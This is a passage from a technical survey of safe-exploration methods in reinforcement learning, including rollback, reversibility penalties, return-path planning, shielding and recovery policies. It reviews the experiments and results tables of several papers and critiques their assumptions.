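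The rollback rule depends heavily on these penalties. Every Q-value starts at −1 and T is 3, so at first a rollback happens whenever the total is −3 or lower. The first ordinary step in CliffWalking gives about −2.5, which doesn't trigger a rollback, while a fall gives about −102 and an illegal drop-off in Taxi gives about −11. The rule therefore mostly detects penalties that the designers of the two environments already wrote into the reward. This is also implicit supervision, and the designer has to tune T to the size of the rewards.

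### Which part of the method does the work?

Sorstkins and colleagues ran every combination of the three components for 100,000 episodes per world. In the table, "larger updates" means that updates are scaled by a factor of P = 1.1 when the threshold is passed. All figures are averages per episode.

| Agent | CliffWalking: return | Falls | Rollbacks | Taxi: return | Illegal actions | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
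| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | – | −1,652.9 | 110.217 | – |
| Larger updates only | −398.2 | 2.174 | – | −1,654.2 | 110.269 | – |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | – | −1,686.1 | 111.805 | – |
| Reversibility penalty and larger updates | −424.1 | 2.354 | – | −1,683.2 | 111.632 | – |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | 2.4 | −551.8 | 0.033 | 110.3 |
| Rollback and larger updates | −174.4 | 0.004 | 2.3 | −552.0 | 0.063 | 110.2 |
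| Rollback and reversibility penalty | −181.5 | 0.004 | 3.5 | −567.7 | 0.017 | 111.7 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | 3.4 | −567.1 | 0.069 | 111.5 |

The full method, which combines the reversibility penalty with rollback, cut falls by 99.8 percent and illegal actions by 99.9 percent. Rollback alone did as well, with slightly higher returns. The penalty alone did worse than plain Q-learning in both worlds. Sorstkins and colleagues attribute this to frequent harmless loops and resets distorting the reversibility estimate. They recommend rollback as the default and advise using the penalty sparingly, and only alongside rollback.

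### Cancelled mistakes

In Taxi, plain Q-learning made about 110 illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode, and the full method made about 111 rollbacks. The agent evidently still attempted illegal actions about as often, but the rollbacks cancelled them.

The higher returns also come from the rollbacks. The published averages for steps, falls, deliveries and rollbacks match the published returns only if a cancelled step scores 0, with neither the penalty nor the ordinary step deduction. The rollback-only Taxi runs averaged 110.3 rollbacks. If each had incurred the usual 10-point penalty, the return would have been about −1,655, almost exactly that of plain Q-learning. In CliffWalking, a 100-point penalty for each of the 2.4 rollbacks would give a return of about −415, slightly worse than that of plain Q-learning. These calculations assume that every rollback cancelled an illegal action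 or a fall, which may not be true.

Rollbacks did not make the agents faster either. With the full method, the average episode length rose from 181 to 183 steps in CliffWalking and from 682 to 699 in Taxi. The share of Taxi episodes with a delivery fell from 99.4 to 98.5 percent.

### Did the agents keep what they learned?

The average of 181 steps suggests that every episode started with a fresh Q-table. The shortest safe route in CliffWalking takes 13 steps. An agent that kept its Q-values from one episode to the next would find a route close to that early on, so its average over 100,000 episodes would be far below 181. Sorstkins and colleagues call the episodes "independent" but do not state whether the Q-values carry over.

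The number of falls supports the same conclusion. The rollback rule stops working once the agent has learned that an action is bad, because each cancelled fall still lowers the Q-value of that move. After four attempts, the Q-value is between −35 and −40, so three times that value is below −105. A fall, at about −102, is then not low enough to trigger a rollback, and the fifth attempt goes through. An agent with a lasting table would soon use up these cancellations along the whole cliff. The shortest route runs along the edge, and with 10 percent random moves, an agent following it would step off about once every four episodes. The full method, however, recorded one fall in 270 episodes.

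If the Q-tables were reset before each episode, the experiment shows what happens in an agent's first episode, repeated 100,000 times, so it doesn't tell us whether an agent with rollback eventually learns to stay away from the cliff.

Fresh tables would also change the meaning of the result for the reversibility penalty. In CliffWalking, Φ starts at 0.1 and each result moves it by only 1 percent of the remaining distance, so ten returns in a row would raise it to just 0.19. With 181 steps spread over about 150 combinations of square and move, most estimates would hardly change. The penalty, with λ = 0.6, would stay close to 0.54 for every action, reversible or not. If Φ also started afresh when the Q-values did, the ablation shows that a nearly constant penalty does not help, but not whether a well-trained reversibility estimate would.

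Such an estimate might not help in these worlds anyway, because the harm in them is reversible. An agent that falls off the cliff can walk back to the square it fell from. An illegal drop-off leaves the taxi where it was, so it looks perfectly reversible, like the moves of the Khepera robot with its wheels stuck. With K = 2, the estimate would in time also penalise steps towards the goal, since an agent that makes steady progress does not return to a square within two moves.

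Rollback requires an environment that can be restored to an earlier state. It happens only after the agent has acted and received the penalty, so the mug robot would have to knock the mug off the table before rollback could return it there unbroken. A simulator can do this by reloading a saved state. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that rollback can be difficult in real systems and leave the search for real-world equivalents to future work.

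## How can a model or simulator check for a way back before the agent acts?

A simulator lets the agent try an action and look for a way back before acting in the real world, whereas rollback cancels a mistake the agent has already made. The mug robot would push a simulated mug, find that a simulated pull returns it to the centre, and only then push the real one. The value of this check depends on how closely the model matches the world and on which states count as a successful return.

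### Exploring with a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel applied this idea to an agent that is still learning how its world works. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each possible set of transition rules. Before every step, the agent replans, looking for the most informative exploration policy that would still let it get home with probability at least δ if somebody recalled it.

The agent's plan for getting home must not depend on information it lacks. Suppose there are two possible worlds, and the way home leads through a different passage in each. An agent that can't tell the worlds apart doesn't know which passage to take. The constraint therefore requires a single return policy whose chance of success, averaged over the agent's belief, is at least δ.

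Merging the possible worlds into one average model can overstate the agent's chance of getting back. One of Moldovan and Abbeel's test worlds is a grid of squares with heights from 1 to 5, where the agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time. In one layout, the way back crosses an unseen square that would block the agent at one of its five possible heights, so the probability of getting back is 0.8. Trying again doesn't help, because a square that blocks the agent once will always block it. In the average model, however, every attempt to cross succeeds with probability 0.8, and a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was, free to try again. The probability v of getting back then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v, so v = 1.

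Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact solution for large problems. They use a lower bound instead. The agent plans in the average model but pays a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-\bar P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

P is the transition probability in one possible world, and P̄ is its average over the belief. For the unseen square, σ is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32 per attempt. The equation becomes v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, so v = 0.6. This estimate is too low, which is safer than an overestimate, but an agent that requires 0.7 would refuse a move it should have been allowed to make.

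They also simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in one, and over 15,000 steps it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain (measured as entropy) by 3,214. When the required probability of getting home was 0.98, the reduction was 7,680, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. The constraint helped the rover explore because the rover could learn nothing more once it was stuck. Applying the 0.98 constraint to the average model worked as badly as having no constraint.

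This method needs no safety labels beyond the choice of a home state. But Moldovan and Abbeel took the slope limits from the rover's specifications and wrote them into the transition rules.

### Safe, reachable and returnable

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, give each state an unknown safety value r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h. The agent knows where every action leads, starts in a small set of states known to be safe, and can take noisy measurements of r as it explores. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, has to judge whether the remaining states are safe without visiting them.

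The method assumes that nearby states have similar safety values. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and gives a margin of error for each prediction, provides a lower bound on the safety value r at each state explored so far. A constant L limits how fast r can change with distance. If the lower bound at one state is 5, L is 2 and the safety threshold is 0, every state within a distance of 2.5 must be safe.

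That isn't enough for the agent to go there. Given a set S of states that it has already cleared, it may visit only the states in

$$R(S)=R^{\text{safe}}(S)\cap R^{\text{reach}}(S)\cap \bar R^{\text{ret}}\big(R^{\text{safe}}(S),S\big)$$

SafeMDP lets the agent visit a state only if the agent can classify it as safe, can reach it in one step from S (the states already cleared), and can get back from it to S, in any number of steps, without leaving the safe states. Among the states that pass all three tests, SafeMDP looks for those where a measurement could help to clear more states. It sends the agent to the one it is least certain about, takes a measurement and repeats the process. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can reach safely, up to a chosen accuracy.

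Their test used a smaller piece of Mars, 120 by 70 metres, with a crater the rover could not leave and a hill it could not climb. The rover could manage slopes of 30 degrees, but they set the threshold at 25 degrees to leave a margin. At that threshold, the rover can climb about 0.47 metres per one-metre step. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Method | Result |
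|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area |
| No return condition | Soon stuck, with no safe path to its next target |
| Return condition, but no safety threshold | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Safe and returnable, but no preference for states that extend the safe set | Stayed safe, explored only a small part |
| Random exploration | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

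A planned return protects the agent only if the model includes whatever could block the return. The method that required a way back but had no safety threshold failed because its transition model treated Mars as flat, so the agent appeared able to return from every state.

Turchetta and colleagues used narrower margins of error than their proof requires, so the proof does not cover this run. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) later made exploration more efficient by changing how the algorithm updates its sets. Both versions need a sensor that measures danger, which in effect gives a noisy safety label at each measured state. A rover can measure slopes, but it is less clear what sensor the mug robot could use to measure how close the mug is to breaking.

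### Planning a way back to the previous state

Pflueger and Everett do without such measurements. Their algorithm, SAVMPC ("safety assessment via model-predictive control"), needs a simulator that it can query, without access to the equations inside. They assume that the world is deterministic and that the unsafe states form a positive invariant set. When the agent is in state x, SAVMPC works as follows:

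1. The policy proposes an action, and the simulator predicts the next state x′.
2. A planner looks for a sequence of at most T actions that leads from x′ back to within a distance δ of x. It uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many random variations of a plan and favours the ones that come closest to the target.
3. If the planner finds such a sequence, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise the policy proposes another one. After a set number of refusals, the trajectory ends.

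If the return is exact, it proves that x′ is safe, because the agent could not get back to the safe state x from an unsafe one. The agent starts in a safe state, so repeating the argument at each step covers the whole trajectory. Failing to find a way back does not prove that x′ is unsafe, because the return may take more than T steps or the random search may have missed it. In those cases, SAVMPC rejects a safe action.

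### What the tolerance lets through

In a continuous world, a random search almost never hits an exact state, so δ has to be greater than zero. This weakens the proof, because the plan now ends in some state y within δ of x, and invariance shows only that x′ is safe if y is safe. If x is more than δ away from every unsafe state, y must be safe and the proof still works. But x′ may be closer to an unsafe state than x was, so the next step can begin without that margin.

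Short steps cause a bigger problem because the condition also accepts a plan of zero actions, so any action that moves the agent by no more than δ passes immediately. With δ = 0.15, a robot that moves 0.1 per step could drive into a pit without the planner having to find a way out. To prevent this, one could make every step longer than δ or separately reject any action that ends the simulated episode.

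The distance also mixes quantities with different units, such as positions, angles and speeds. In a cart-pole task where the pole's limit is 12 degrees (about 0.21 radians), with a δ of 0.15, a pole leaning at 0.20 radians would count as having returned to 0.05 radians if nothing else had changed.

Pflueger and Everett measured the effect of the tolerance δ with a simulated robot that drove at random among 15 obstacles for 300,000 trajectories of ten steps. They compared SAVMPC's classification of each action with that of a safety oracle. The two disagreed 264,064 times with δ = 0.075 and 27,974 times with δ = 0.15, or about 8.8 and 0.9 percent of the classifications if every trajectory ran its full length. The average distance from a disagreement to the nearest constraint was 0.302 with the smaller δ and 0.081 with the larger one. With the smaller δ, the planner often missed its target even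 in open space, so SAVMPC rejected many actions far from any obstacle.

In every disagreement, SAVMPC refused a safe action. It never approved an unsafe one at either setting, although Pflueger and Everett warn that a looser tolerance makes such approvals more likely. An action that led to a collision after a short enough step would have met their condition as defined. Either no such step occurred or the program handled collisions separately, so the result can't be assumed to hold for robots that move in smaller steps.

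### Training with the check switched on

Pflueger and Everett then compared five agents on two simulated tasks. In the cart-pole task, the reward rose as the pole leaned further, to encourage the agent to approach the 12-degree limit. In the navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal on the far side of a sinkhole. The table gives averages over ten runs, including the share of training episodes that ended in a constraint violation.

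| Agent | Cart-pole: final reward | Violations | Navigation: final reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no check | 542 | 77.3% | 959 | 4.6% |
| PPO with RAC | 539 | 35.1% | 968 | 4.0% |
| Leave No Trace | 120 | 58.5% | 376 | 6.1% |
| PPO with a safety oracle | 538 | 0% | 782 | 0% |
| PPO with SAVMPC | 534 | 0% | 843 | 0% |

SAVMPC matched the safety oracle on violations, and in the cart-pole task it lost almost no reward by doing so. In navigation, both shielded agents earned less reward than plain PPO, but SAVMPC earned 61 more than the oracle. Pflueger and Everett attribute this to SAVMPC's extra caution, which leaves a smaller space that takes less time to explore. However, the standard deviations were 101 and 88, so the difference could easily be chance.

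The two learned methods started at a disadvantage. RAC, which refuses actions that a classifier scores as hard to reverse, had to train its classifier during these runs, whereas in Grinsztajn and colleagues' own cart-pole test the classifier had already learned from a random policy's falls. Leave No Trace, which relies on the Q-values of a backward policy, also had to learn from accidents. It ran on a different base algorithm too, so some of the gap in reward may be unrelated to reversibility. The biggest disadvantage was that neither method could see the next state before acting. The comparison shows how much a perfect forecast helps, and a method that has one would be expected to cause fewer accidents.

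### Does the simulator already contain the label?

In all these tests, the simulator ended the trajectory when the agent violated a constraint. This makes unsafe states impossible to leave, even where the physics would allow recovery. A controller might well bring a real pole upright again from 13 degrees, and a wheeled robot can often back away after bumping into an obstacle. Without this rule, the planner could find these ways back, and SAVMPC would allow the actions. The 12-degree limit and the minimum distance from the sinkhole are therefore safety labels that somebody wrote into the simulator. In navigation, the reward also included a penalty of 100 for ending an episode early.

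An engineer who has such a rule can also simulate the action and check whether the rule ends the episode. Searching for a way back adds information when the agent hasn't yet broken the rule but can no longer avoid breaking it, as when a pole is falling too fast to catch. The search would be most useful where nobody has written a rule and physics alone makes the failure permanent. Pflueger and Everett describe such cases, including a fast robot that flips over on rough ground and a factory arm that drops a peg out of reach. Tests on these would give much better evidence of whether SAVMPC can replace safety labels than tests on a pole with a fixed limit.

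The planner in these experiments also used the same dynamics that the agent acted in. If training happens entirely in a simulator, a violation does no real harm, so preventing it has little value in itself. The check matters when the agent acts in the real world and the simulator is used only to predict the result. The predicted result and the planned way back can then both be wrong, and the experiments don't measure how often.

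Randomness can make the check wrong even with a correct simulator. When a simulated push leaves the mug at the edge, as it does four times out of five, the planner finds a way back and approves the push. The real push can still knock the mug onto the floor.

### Returning to a set known to be safe

Some related methods require a written definition of safety, but their guarantee holds whether or not the agent can leave unsafe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model predictive shielding, in which the designer specifies the safe states. The robot also has a two-part backup policy. A recovery policy tries to bring the robot to rest, and a second policy keeps it there. For a walking robot, "at rest" means standing upright. The states in which the second policy can keep the robot safe forever form a positive invariant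 set, which is desirable in this case.

Before each step, the shield simulates the learned policy's next action, followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. If the simulated robot reaches the invariant set without leaving the safe states, the action leads to a recoverable state and the robot carries it out. If not, the backup policy acts for that step. The learned policy gets control back as soon as one of its actions passes this check, so the robot may slow down briefly without stopping.

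The proof of safety starts with the robot in a recoverable state. An action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state. If an action fails the check, the backup policy takes over from the current recoverable state and follows a route that the check has already covered. Either way the next state is recoverable, so the robot never leaves the safe states. This holds for any learned policy, because the proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses actions.

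Bastani tested the shield on a cart that had to move slowly to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned policy was safe even without a shield. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy was almost never in a safe state, while the shielded policy always was. A shield without the recovery policy was just as safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could never leave the invariant set.

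A poor recovery policy also makes the robot slower than necessary. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a backup policy that brakes hard in front of an obstacle and leaves the robot stopped there. The paper measures the loss as "recovery regret", the expected gap in performance between the backup policy and the best possible policy in the states where the backup policy takes over. To reduce this loss, it uses a planner that looks for a safe route with a high reward, such as one around the obstacle.

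### When the model itself is uncertain

Bastani's proof requires a known, deterministic world. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random outcomes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli object that the extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee. Their own shield learns initially unknown dynamics from the agent's experience.

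They call a state ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the learned policy's next action followed by the backup policy brings the system into the invariant set within N steps, without leaving the safe states on the way. An obvious way to test this is to run many simulations and allow the action only if all of them succeed. An action with failure probability ε passes K simulations with probability (1 − ε)^K. To keep that below a level η, one needs

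$$K \ge \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and η = 0.01, checking one action takes about 460,000 simulations. Goodall and Belardinelli give 46,000, which is the figure for ε = 10⁻⁴. Either number is far too many to run at every step.

Their shield calculates the uncertainty instead. Gaussian processes predict each next state as a normal distribution, which the shield carries forward through the N steps. The region within z standard deviations of the mean must lie inside the safe set at every step and inside the invariant set at the last step. For ε = 10⁻⁴, z is about 3.72. Suppose the limit for a pole is 0.15 radians and the predicted lean is 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the upper end of the region is 0.124 and the shield can allow the action. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it is 0.162 and the backup policy takes over. The shield is strictest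 where the agent has little data, because the predictions there are more uncertain.

The tolerances add up over an episode. If each of 1,000 steps has a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the total risk can reach 0.1, so the shield guarantees only that an episode has at least a 90% chance of being safe. That guarantee also requires accurate error margins for the learned model. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the margins were inaccurate early in training and that the agent violated constraints. Like a precedence classifier, the shield needs some experience before it can protect the agent, and the designer must also supply a backup policy and an invariant set from the start.

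By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in every test run in ten simulated environments. Among the methods with a perfect safety record, it had the highest average reward in five environments and tied for the highest in two. The comparison included Bastani's shield and the 2024 version with a planner, both of which had the exact dynamics and worlds without noise. Caution sometimes reduced the agent's reward. In a cart-pole task that rewarded movement, it scored 31, while a method that limits only the expected number of violations scored 152 and was safe 98 percent of the time.

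The most complex environment was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables. The shield had a perfect record there because it overrode the learned policy at every step, and the robot collected the full 1,000 points for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method's usefulness depends on the quality of the backup policy and the size of the invariant set. Finding a large enough set remains an open problem for robots that make and break contact with the ground.

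### Comparing "carry on" with "go back" in language models

When a language model works on a text problem, the state is the text written so far. A simulator can therefore predict the effect of each step perfectly, and deleting the last step restores the previous state exactly. Deciding whether to go back is harder, since the model may still be able to correct its mistake without doing so.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, study this question in on-policy distillation, a form of training in which a small "student" model attempts problems and a larger "teacher" model shows it what to do at each point. The student had 9 billion parameters and the teacher 27 billion. When the student makes an error, the method runs several continuations by the teacher from the faulty text and several from the text with the error removed. Both groups get the same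 remaining budget of steps and text. If p_cont and p_roll are the shares of these attempts that solve the problem, the labels are:

| Label | Condition | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | p_cont is at least 0.50 | Keep the error and learn the teacher's correction |
| Irreversible but avoidable | p_cont is at most 0.25 and p_roll is at least 0.50 | Roll back and try again |
| Ambiguous | Anything else | Train as usual |

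Here, "irreversible" means only that a particular teacher did not recover from the error within a particular budget, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of the field. A better teacher or a larger budget could make the same error recoverable, much as a larger K can raise an action's degree of reversibility.

Jiang and colleagues labelled 200 errors on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Of these, 65 were recoverable, 34 irreversible but avoidable and 101 ambiguous. For the recoverable errors, the success rate was on average 18.5 percentage points higher when continuing than when rolling back. For the irreversible ones, it was 100 points lower, meaning that the teacher never solved the problem from the faulty text and always solved it after a rollback. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, since an error counts as irreversible only if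 rolling back does better by at least 25 points.

A common alternative is to distrust the student's text wherever student and teacher disagree strongly. Jiang and colleagues compared this signal with a measure based on a separate set of the teacher's attempts. They scored each by AUC, the probability that a signal ranks a random pair of errors, one of each kind, in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Disagreement scored 0.392, and the measure based on the teacher's attempts scored a perfect 1.000. However, these particular errors may have been easy to tell apart without any replay. The test left out the ambiguous half of the errors, and the type of action alone scored 0.000, which becomes a perfect score when the ranking is reversed.

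The effect on training is better evidence. On 30 competition problems kept out of training, students trained with the labels solved 57.8 percent, averaged over three runs, compared with 51.7 percent for the best of three other training methods. The difference is about two problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the average success rate rose from 27.0 to 30.7 percent. On a larger set of 60 competition problems, success fell from 58.3 to 55.0 percent without rollbacks and to 48.3 percent without the rule that keeps recoverable errors. So most of the benefit came from recognising which errors didn't need undoing.

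However, the extra attempts meant that training with the labels used about three times as much text from the teacher as the other methods did, and some of the gain may come from that additional text. Jiang and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit and suggest training a model to predict the label from the current state alone, with the option to abstain. They also call for tests with real tools, where replay is harder to arrange. An agent can delete a wrong line of algebra and try again, but deleting a sent email from its own record doesn't undo sending it.

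## What should happen when an action fails the check?

The intervention rule is the test that determines when to overrule the forward policy. When it rejects an action, the agent still has to do something, and there are four common responses. Each gives the forward policy different experience to learn from.

The response that requires the least work is to draw another action from the same policy, as RAC and SQRL do. This works only if the policy produces an acceptable action reasonably often. A policy that assigns nearly all its probability to one bad action will keep producing it, so resampling needs a fallback. SQRL takes the action with the lowest risk score, and SAVMPC ends the trajectory after a set number of rejections.

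Ending the episode gives the forward policy a clear signal to avoid the action, because the policy loses all later rewards. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot then needs a hard reset. A person can also intervene, either by choosing the action or, as in Xie and colleagues' method, by resetting the scene when the agent sends a request.

The last option is to hand control to a recovery policy, much as Leave No Trace switches to its backward policy in an early abort. The robot can then keep working without a person, but its training data will contain actions from both policies.

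### A second policy for getting out of danger

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, somebody has to wipe up the milk before learning can continue. Returning to the start whenever danger is near would be slow or impossible, so the paper's recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state.

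A risk critic, trained like the safety critic in SQRL, estimates the discounted probability of a future constraint violation. The agent compares this estimate with a threshold ε:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{forward}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t^{\text{forward}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_t^{\text{recovery}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The critic scores pairs of a state and an action, so the agent can replace a bad action before taking it. If the critic scored only states, the agent could detect a bad state only after reaching it. The recovery policy learns to choose actions with low risk scores, either directly or by planning ahead with a learned model, depending on the version.

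Recovery RL trains both its critic and its recovery policy on recorded violations before the forward policy starts learning. In one simulated task, a gripper had to pull a red block out from among others, and a rule labelled any tilt of 15 degrees or more as a violation. To produce the recordings, a script guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise near it, so that blocks toppled. Of the 20,000 recorded steps, 363 were violations. Results remained good with only 1,000 recorded steps, which would include about 18 violations if the proportion stayed the same, but were much worse without any pre-training. Recovery RL therefore depends on safety labels, though possibly not on many.

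When the recovery policy takes over, the agent stores the step twice. Suppose the forward policy proposes pushing the mug, but the recovery policy leaves it alone and it stays at the centre. The critic and the recovery policy learn from a copy that records the action the robot actually took. The forward policy's copy records the proposed push with the same result. In that copy the push has no effect, so the forward policy can learn that proposing it there is pointless. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action in the forward policy's copy instead, the agent rarely completed the block task.

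### Did the takeovers prevent violations?

The simulated tests covered six tasks, with ten runs per method. Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to each count to avoid dividing by zero. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method. Most of the competing methods had the same critic and recordings, so the advantage came largely from the separate recovery policy. In the two block tasks, however, only the version of Recovery RL that planned with a model clearly beat the others.

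When violations are rare, the ratio is sensitive to small changes in their number. An agent with 100 successes scores 20.2 if it has 4 violations and 10.1 if it has 9.

The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, but the test included only two competing methods and three runs of each method. Beforehand, the researchers recorded 6,000 steps, including 649 violations that they produced by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle.

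Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. In the main block task it was in control in at least 95 percent of cases, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy failed to avert it. They suggest calling a person in such cases. This would not have helped on the physical robot, where the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations. Calling a person depends on the critic detecting the danger, and even a correct alarm can come too late for the person to act.

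### Credit for somebody else's rescue

Recovery RL trains its forward policy with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that another policy chose. PPO, which many robot projects use, is on-policy. It makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and this update assumes that the policy being trained chose them.

Suppose the forward policy seldom pulls the mug back from the edge, but the recovery policy always does. If PPO treats those pulls as the forward policy's own actions, its update no longer moves the policy towards higher reward. The usual correction is to weight each action by its probability under the forward policy divided by its probability under the recovery policy. This fails when a recovery controller always picks one motor command from a continuous range, because the controller has no probability density to divide by.

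Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, avoid the division. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities, the forward policy's choices and the recovery policy's choices. Only the forward policy's choices depend on the parameters θ that training adjusts, so the other factors drop out of the gradient:

$$\nabla J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,G(\tau) \sum_{t} m_t\, \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta)\Big]$$

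J^mix is the expected return when both policies share control, and G(τ) is the return of one trajectory. The factor m_t is 1 when the agent is in the safe region, where the forward policy acts, and 0 when the recovery policy acts. The sum therefore skips the recovery steps, but the return still includes their consequences, so a push that leads to a failed recovery counts against the forward policy.

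The proof requires a fixed recovery policy that takes over based only on the state. It doesn't cover takeover rules that depend on the proposed action, such as the one in Recovery RL and most reversibility checks, because the forward policy's choices then affect how often the recovery policy takes over.

Daneshmand and colleagues also think that storing proposed actions, as Recovery RL does, biases PPO. This is doubtful when the state alone triggers the takeover. The ignored proposal then cannot affect what happens next, so its contribution to the gradient averages out to zero, adding noise but not bias.

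### What SafeExplorer gained

SafeExplorer also uses the outcome of a rescue to calculate the value of the state where the rescue began, so the agent does not have to learn that value. If control returns to the forward policy after k steps, the value is γ^k times the value of the state where that policy resumes. SafeExplorer also trains the forward policy to imitate the recovery controller, but only on successful rescues.

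The tests used three simulated robots: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Each had a recovery controller trained beforehand to keep it upright. The table shows the number of falls during training, averaged over ten runs. CPO is an established method that limits expected falls without a recovery controller.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
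|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO with Recovery RL's way of storing steps | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| SafeExplorer, including falls while training the recovery controller | 183 | 18,589 | 6,299 |

SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 compared with PPO. Counting the recovery controller's own falls reduces these factors to 21, 2.0 and 2.8, though several training runs can share one controller. CPO had about as few falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant without a recovery controller, but it earned less reward (1,153 against 2,698 on Ant, for example).

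Removing the bias alone did not produce these results. Skipping the recovery steps without the other two components lowered the reward on all three robots compared with the uncorrected version. It also increased the number of falls on two of them, including Ant, where falls rose from about 4,500 to 50,000. Most of the improvement on Ant came from imitating successful rescues.

To see why, Daneshmand and colleagues recorded every state in which Ant left the safe region and replayed the recovery controller from there. With SafeExplorer, Ant left the region 16,366 times and survived 91.3 percent of those exits, which means about 1,400 rescues failed. Without the imitation component, it left 35,150 times and survived 70.4 percent, which means about 10,400 failed. The controller was the same in both cases, so with imitation the forward policy had apparently learned to leave the region less often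 and in states from which recovery was easier. The comparison covers only one training run of each version, and survival rates hardly differed on the other two robots, whose controllers were reliable.

### How early to take over

A lower risk threshold makes the recovery policy act sooner, but the critic's discount matters just as much. As in SQRL, the discount limits how far ahead the critic can detect danger. On the surgical robot, Recovery RL used a discount of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.05, so even a certain collision triggers a takeover only if it is at most five steps away. A discount closer to 1 gives earlier warnings, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that a discount too close to 1 spreads high risk scores over so many states that safe and unsafe ones become hard to tell apart. They tuned both numbers separately for each task.

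SafeExplorer's threshold is a distance from the upright pose. When Daneshmand and colleagues fixed it at a quarter of its maximum, Ant fell only 4 times in training but earned a reward of 990, roughly what it gets for staying upright through an episode. At the full distance, it fell 25,700 times and earned 469. Starting with a small safe region and widening it steadily led to 866 falls and a reward of 2,698. For Go1, fixing the distance at half the maximum gave nearly the same reward as widening, with 390 falls instead of 830.

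Taking over early helps only if the recovery policy is competent. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the walker fell about 38,000 times when trained with PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues tested three recovery controllers on states from which the walker would almost always fall without help. With the controller that rescued the walker from 97 percent of these states, falls dropped to 9,600. With the other two, which rescued it from 72 and 58 percent, falls rose to about 120,000 and 116,000, and the walker learned almost nothing. They recommend testing the recovery controller this way before training on the task begins.

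### Whose risk should the critic measure?

A risk score depends on who acts after the proposed action. Suppose the mug robot's forward policy always pushes from the centre and pulls from the edge. Without discounting, the probabilities that the mug eventually falls are:

| Next action | If the forward policy carries on | If the best recovery policy takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the mug at the centre | 1 | 0 |
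| Pull it back from the edge | 1 | 0.1 |
| Push it from the centre | 1 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 0.25, a critic that assumes the forward policy stays in control would reject all three actions, even leaving the mug alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* compares this to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, decides they are dangerous and so never learns to drive on them. With an instructor ready to take the wheel, the learner could practise there.

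The paper attributes this problem to Recovery RL, whose critic is trained before the forward policy has learned to avoid anything. But Thananjeyan and colleagues define their score for the forward and recovery policies acting together, so it should become less pessimistic as the recovery policy improves. The alternative, DEA-RRL, scores each action by the risk that remains if the best recovery policy takes over right after it. This score is a discounted version of the dead-end value −Q_D. No policy has a lower risk than the best recovery policy, so at the same threshold DEA-RRL allows every action that a critic tied to the forward policy would allow, and possibly more.

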